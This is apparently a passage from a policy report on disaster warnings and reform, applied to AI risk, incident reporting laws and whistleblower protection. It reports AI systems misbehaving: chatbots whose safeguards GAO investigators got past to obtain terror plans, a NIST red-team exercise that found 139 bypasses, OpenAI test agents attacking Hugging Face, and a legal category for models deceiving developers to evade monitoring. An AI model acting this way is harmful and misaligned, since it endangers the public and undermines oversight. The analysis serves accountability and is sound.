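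The Lords committee wanted a parliamentary body to monitor whether governments carry out recommendations. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, had found that parliamentary committees fully followed up only six of 68 public inquiries since 1990, IFSEC Global reported. The Lords committee also called it "inexcusable" that successive governments had not implemented the recommendations its predecessor made in 2014, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *What's on the horizon for the conduct of Public Inquiries?* (2024). The government accepted six of the committee's nine recommendations in February 2025, but the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) noted in June that how to get inquiry recommendations implemented was still unresolved.

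### Campaigners and organised interests

A warning may lead to reform only if an organised group campaigns for action on it. Relatives of the September 11 victims campaigned for the commission and then for its recommendations, and Congress enacted the main ones within five months.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared American political responses to several kinds of disaster, including earthquakes and hurricanes. Scientists and engineers had formed an organised community around earthquakes, and they used each new one to press for better prevention. No comparable group had formed around hurricanes, so debate after them tended to be about relief. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), which also covers the September 11 attacks, Birkland argued that a disaster creates an opportunity to learn but does not guarantee that anyone will.

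The seven cases only partly support the idea that organised outside pressure leads to reform. NASA redesigned the booster joint without a campaign by outsiders, because it could hardly fly the shuttle again with the old one. Anti-nuclear groups in Japan had been active for decades before 2011, but the government separated the regulator from the ministry that promoted nuclear power only after the accident. The families of the 737 MAX victims were well organised and had skilled lawyers, but they could not get Boeing tried on criminal charges.

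Pressure helps most where the people in charge can safely do nothing. NASA's engineers couldn't ignore a joint that had just destroyed a shuttle. Congress, however, could easily have left the intelligence agencies as they were. Organised interests also resist reform. The Defense Department's allies limited the new intelligence director's powers, and Congress exempted two new versions of the MAX from a rule it had passed two years earlier.

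Australian researchers found that supportive coalitions had helped influential royal commissions. They selected three successful commissions from a pool of about 130, according to IPAA's *New policy influence research highlights clear lessons for practice*. They did not examine unsuccessful ones, so they could not tell whether those also had supportive coalitions.

### The size of the disaster

The size of a disaster may explain reform better than differences between the warnings do, and the table gives some support for this. The September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, and Fukushima, which displaced about 150,000, produced the largest new institutions. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and has so far produced no binding change.

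The two 737 MAX crashes are strong evidence against a simple link between the number of deaths and reform. The first killed 189 people and led to a bulletin, a directive and work on new software. Though fewer people died in the second, 157, regulators grounded the fleet within days because a second crash made the first very hard to dismiss as bad luck.

The wider set of cases in Boin and colleagues also includes some where the extent of reform did not match the number of deaths. In the 1990s the Belgian police failed to stop Marc Dutroux, who abducted six girls, four of whom died. Huge public marches followed, two ministers resigned and the government reformed the police. In 2001 a wedding hall in Jerusalem collapsed and killed 23 people. A commission urged major restructuring, but the Israeli government changed nothing. The Belgian case suggests that public anger depends on who the victims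 were and how the authorities had treated them, as well as on how many died.

The size of a disaster is also a poor guide to the content of the reform that follows. The number of deaths on 11 September may explain why Congress felt it had to act, but explaining why it chose a merged homeland security department requires knowing what had already been proposed.

### Does blame get in the way?

Researchers often argue that blame and learning compete. Resodihardjo explains that people hide their mistakes if they expect to lose their jobs over them. Paul 't Hart, one of the scholars behind the 14-crisis comparison, has said that the search for culprits pushes policy lessons aside (Donaldson 2016, *Paul 't Hart on why royal commissions fall short on policy learning*). The Columbia board's confidential interviews and Porter Goss's refusal to discipline CIA officers rested on a similar belief.

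Boin and colleagues rated the damage to leaders and the depth of policy change in each of the 14 crises, and their ratings do not show a trade-off between the two. Leaders suffered some damage in seven crises, five of which led to policy reform or something more far-reaching. In the other seven, leaders escaped damage or gained, and only two of those crises led to change on that scale.

With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, about one time in seven. The scholars warned that they had not selected the crises for systematic comparison. Public anger could also have caused both the damage and the reform. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that a government must choose between holding leaders to account and changing its policies. The argument about candour is stronger for junior staff, whose testimony an inquiry needs most.

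### The warnings nobody went back to find

All four explanations share a difficulty. Inquiries search the files after a disaster but seldom search those of similar organisations where nothing went wrong, so nobody knows how many equally good warnings were not followed by a disaster.

Suppose a country has 10,000 chemical plants, and ten of them explode in one year. Investigators find that someone had written a warning about each of the ten, and newspapers correctly report that there was a warning before every explosion. The significance of that fact depends on how many of the other 9,990 plants also had a warning on file.

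| Invented figures | Warnings uncommon | Warnings common |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Plants with a warning on file | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| Explosions | 10 | 10 |
| Explosions with a prior warning | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a plant with a warning explodes | 1 in 200 | 1 in 900 |

The investigators see the same ten files in both columns. If warnings are uncommon, a plant with a warning has a 5 in 1,000 chance of exploding, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the average plant. If warnings are common, a plant with a warning is only slightly more likely to explode than average. In both columns, when a manager ignores a warning, the plant will almost always not explode.

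A warning sign that predicts disaster poorly can still justify a precaution. Suppose an explosion would cost $500 million and a repair certain to prevent it costs $1 million. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $2.5 million, so the repair is worth making even though 199 out of 200 such repairs would be unnecessary. If the chance is 1 in 900, the expected loss is about $560,000, which is less than the cost of the repair.

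The quality of the warnings might change this. Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 warnings in the first column included test data, and that eight of the ten explosions happened at those 40 plants. A warning with test data would then carry a 1 in 5 chance of an explosion, and any sensible manager would act on it. But investigators who read only the ten files would find test data in eight of them without knowing whether such data were rare or routine in the other 1,990.

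For the real cases, most of these numbers are unavailable. Richard Clarke's estimate of hundreds of thousands of threat reports before September 11 does not show how many were as good as the Phoenix memo. OpenAI has not said how many alerts resembled the one its staff dismissed on 27 June 2026. The table includes swine flu because it is a well-known false alarm, and less famous ones leave fewer records.

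People sometimes prevent a disaster by acting on a warning, so a warning without a disaster is not necessarily a false alarm. If the wall at Tokai had prevented all flooding in 2011, the prefecture's forecast might have attracted no attention.

An inquiry could reduce the problem by sampling other warnings that the same office received in the same years and checking what they asked for and what happened to them. The Rogers Commission did something similar when it added the undamaged flights to the O-ring data.

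## What this implies for written warnings about AI risk

An inquiry into an AI disaster would quickly find earlier warnings, because scientists, government auditors, employees and the AI companies themselves have already written many. These written warnings, meaning dated documents that state a danger from an AI system, range from a single published sentence to emails that outsiders have never read. Some would be far more useful to investigators than others.

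### The warnings on record

The older warnings were most useful to investigators when they described how the harm would happen, went to someone who could respond, proposed a remedy and gave a deadline, but few AI warnings do all four.

| Warning | Mechanism | Addressee | Remedy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | None | Nobody in particular | Treat the risk as a global priority | None |
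| "Right to warn" letter, 2024 | Secrecy agreements that silence staff | AI companies | End the agreements; open reporting channels | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Many | Policymakers | None; it reviews evidence | None |
| Government Accountability Office tests, 2026 | Users bypass safeguards and obtain attack plans | Congress; the companies also replied | Hard to specify, because the methods are secret | None |
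| Developers' system cards | Often, with test results | Anyone who reads them | The developer's own safeguards | None, though tied to a release |
| OpenAI staff emails, 2026 | Weak monitoring of tests | Executives | Better monitoring | Unknown |

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the 2023 statement, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so none of them could later claim that the industry had never imagined a catastrophe. No one would be left to hold an inquiry into human extinction, and the statement would not help anyone explain why a particular system failed.

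People who organise open letters want many signatures, so they tend to use broad wording. Such letters have kept appearing, including *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 was narrower. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the letter's 13 signatories, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An inquiry could use the letter as evidence that the companies' files might be missing warnings employees were afraid to write.

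The International AI Safety Report, by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, resembles the Japanese seismologists' 2002 evaluation. Both are careful public assessments by specialists, and each company has to work out what the findings mean for its own plant or product. The document that most damaged TEPCO was its own calculation based on the 2002 evaluation. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an internal test for a danger described in the report.

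Official tests come closer to that. On 18 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported on covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO concluded that its staff could have caused "grave harm" if they had been malicious and acted on the chatbots' plans, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

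The results of official tests are not always published. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The institute never published the finished report, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Company representatives attended the exercise, so some developers may have been warned even though the public was not.

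A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's tests, remaining dangers and safeguards. The card is good evidence of what the developer knew, because the developer wrote it. Internal messages such as the OpenAI emails can show what a particular executive had heard, but investigators may need a subpoena to get them.

### Two GAO reports and an imagined attack

Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who oversaw the 2026 tests, told Cybernews that he fears someone will do something terrible with AI's help, and he expects that "at that point this work will again come to the fore" (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*).

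Suppose he is right, and in 2027 a man attacks an electrical substation. Police discover that he planned it with one of the four chatbots. Investigators ask what the chatbot's developer knew, and they find two GAO reports.

GAO based the earlier report, from 2024, on interviews with eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found that developers' models "may be susceptible to attacks" and that harmful outputs might include instructions for making weapons, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*. Since developers had supplied much of this information, the report shows they knew that safeguards could fail. But it could be used to show this after almost any incident, and about any of the eight companies. It is weaker evidence of what Grok's developer knew, because GAO did not interview that company.

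The 2026 report is more specific. GAO investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, and they needed less than 12 hours with each, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. If the developer's chatbot was one of the two in the grid scenario, GAO had warned the company about this kind of attack. If GAO tested it on the bombing scenario instead, the grid results concerned competitors' products. The published report does not identify which platform produced which plan, so a disaster inquiry would need GAO's files or the company's.

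| Does the report show that the developer... | General report, 2024 | Specific report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| knew users might get past its safeguards? | Yes, if interviewed | Yes |
| knew its chatbot could help plan a grid attack? | No | Only if GAO gave it that scenario |
| knew the model used in 2027 had the weakness? | No | No; GAO tested earlier versions |
| had enough detail to repair it? | No | Not by itself |
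| made the attack easier than a web search would have? | No | No; GAO did not compare them |

The companies have already raised most of these points. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, OpenAI complained that GAO had not always separated what ChatGPT supplied from what the investigators added.

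The decisive evidence would probably be what the developer wrote after reading GAO's findings. OpenAI says it took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and gave them to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody outside the company has verified this. If the developer in the example had run such a check, found that the weakness remained and released the model anyway, investigators would have strong evidence that it knew about the weakness. If the check had found no weakness, the record of it would help the developer's defence. A developer that had never checked would struggle to argue that it took the warning seriously, unless it had asked GAO for the details and been refused.

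### What the law requires companies to report

Several laws now require AI companies to put some dangers in writing. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 with approval from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

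| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
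| Compulsory outside audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Two of its four categories require death or bodily injury. A third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke such deception.

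The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only SB 53's category for deception could plausibly have applied, and lawyers could argue over whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to provoke deception. The earlier sightings of agents sharing notes would have been even harder to classify as reportable. The engineers' records on O-rings and foam consisted largely of similar near misses, few of which SB 53 would require AI companies to report.

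Another duty under SB 53 is more likely to produce a documented prior warning. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. That gives an official a dated record before anything goes wrong. But the law does not let the office order a company to stop using a model, so the official who receives the summary may be able to do little about it.

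SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. They are protected when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report to journalists. The statute covers reports of catastrophic risk and reports that a developer has broken the Act, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework. That is somewhat broader than Sayidali and colleagues suggest when they write that California protects safety disclosures only if the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold.

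Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. The quarterly reports could change who is blamed after an accident, because leaders have often escaped blame by not having heard about a danger, and a director who receives these reports could not easily claim that.

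The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A single death can count as a serious incident. The Act also extends the EU's existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it. Those rules mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, so an employee worried about something dangerous but legal may have little protection.

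American federal law has the same gap. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

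A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Federal warnings would then have a recipient with the power to act on them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and to override only state laws less strict than the bill. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto what they pass.

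### Do lawsuits discourage written warnings?

An internal warning usually reaches an American civil court through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve them. Its lawyers can withhold confidential legal advice, but not an engineer's report just because it is embarrassing. At trial, the people suing can use an email to show that its recipient had been told of a danger, even before proving that the email was accurate. They can also question the recipient under oath about what happened next.

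The state laws change this very little. They exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which keeps the reports from journalists and competitors, but someone suing the company can still request its copy. Only attorneys general can seek the penalties for failing to report. Injured people can still sue under ordinary negligence law, and in New York the RAISE Act preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

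Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, thinks fear of legal discovery discourages companies from keeping such records. Anyone suing for damages must establish a harm, and an honest account of an incident documents the harm and its cause. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he points to a jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction in March 2026, when some 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. He had hoped companies would contribute to a shared system of incident data, but after eight years they have not done so in the way he wanted.

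This is good evidence that companies do not want to share their incidents, but weaker evidence that they do not write them down. McGregor notes that many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and model flaws without calling them harms. Boeing's employees wrote many damaging messages even though every crash in their industry leads to lawsuits. Still, a company that avoids the word "harm" may also avoid asking whether fifty bug reports describe the same danger.

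One remedy is to separate incident reporting meant for learning from reporting meant for punishment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It found that systems rarely serve both purposes, because people will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers.

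By this standard, Illinois has built a system for accountability, because its attorney general both receives every incident report and enforces the law. That is reasonable for grave incidents, which companies must report, but it is unlikely to attract candid accounts of near misses. A separate, protected channel could collect those accounts. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

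Confidential interviews, like those of the Columbia board, could also help investigators after an accident, though courts could not use what witnesses said in them. McGregor suggests that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. Engineers might then make more repairs, but the reasons for them could end up in legally privileged files that no inquiry can read.

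American courts already have a narrower rule that avoids some of this difficulty. Someone suing a company generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. The rule often does not cover the internal report that recommended the repair. Extending it to such reports would encourage frank analysis, but it would also deprive injured people of some of the best evidence about what went wrong.

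Companies also have reasons to keep records. A developer with no records of tests or risk assessments would find it hard to convince a jury that it had been careful.

### When every accident seems foretold

People have predicted so many kinds of AI disaster that someone will be able to point to a matching warning after almost any accident. GAO's 2026 report followed a similar warning that March, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, and CNN published tests in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks. Taipei Times (2026) reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses.

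A document is evidence that a developer was careless only if careless developers are more likely than careful ones to have it on file. If 95% of both groups have received a general warning about misuse, finding that warning in a company's files should not change anyone's opinion of the company. But suppose that 60% of careless developers and only 15% of careful ones have a test result showing a weakness they left unrepaired. Finding such a result multiplies the odds that the company was careless by four (60/15), so an investigator who thought carelessness as likely as not would now put its probability at 80%.

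The figures are invented, but they show why an inquiry should focus most on a warning about the particular system and on how the company responded. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's general warnings about hacking add little to Rob Bonta's case against it.

### A warning that works as a disclaimer

A developer can also use its own warnings to defend itself. If a system card states that a model may help users break into computers, the developer can tell its customers after a break-in that it disclosed the risk. SB 53 gives developers some incentive to warn of everything that might go wrong, because it forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a long list of warnings is unlikely to break that rule.

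But a warning that informs customers of a risk also proves that the developer knew about it. George Tenet's memo declaring war on al-Qaeda counted against him in the same way. Disclosure to customers is also a poor answer to people who never used the product. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer taking a known risk with OpenAI's test agents.

Companies could make their warnings harder to use as disclaimers by attaching a commitment to each one. For example, a system card could include the test result at which the developer would delay a release. A condition agreed in advance would have similarly helped President Ford decide whether to begin the swine flu vaccinations. SB 53 gives this approach some support by letting California fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, but the company writes the framework and can avoid the fine by promising little.

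### Where the comparison breaks down

The Challenger investigators had recovered wreckage and film of smoke coming from the faulty joint. But after an attack planned with a chatbot, people may never agree on how much the chatbot contributed. This dispute is central under SB 53, which excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute and risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

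The difference is smaller for some kinds of AI accident. Agents that break into a company's systems leave logs, and investigators reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face in considerable detail. Some older disasters also lack an agreed cause. American and Ethiopian investigators still disagree about why the sensor failed on the second 737 MAX to crash, and Japanese judges disagreed about whether any practical precaution would have saved the Fukushima plant. The objection is strongest when a person acted on a model's advice, and much weaker when the model acted on its own.

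AI warnings also go out of date faster. The shuttle's booster joint stayed essentially the same from the first objections in 1977 until the accident in 1986. GAO tested chatbots in spring 2026, and by the time it published its report, OpenAI could say the results concerned an older version of ChatGPT, according to *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* in Tom's Guide. That may be a fair defence, but a company that releases models every few months could use it against almost every outside test.

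If the developer has kept the old model and the test prompts, investigators of an AI disaster could rerun the test many times to find out how often the safeguards would have failed on the day of the warning, an advantage the Rogers Commission lacked. They could also try the prompts on competitors' models to see whether the weakness was unusual. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their published safety documents for five years, but it does not require them to keep the models.
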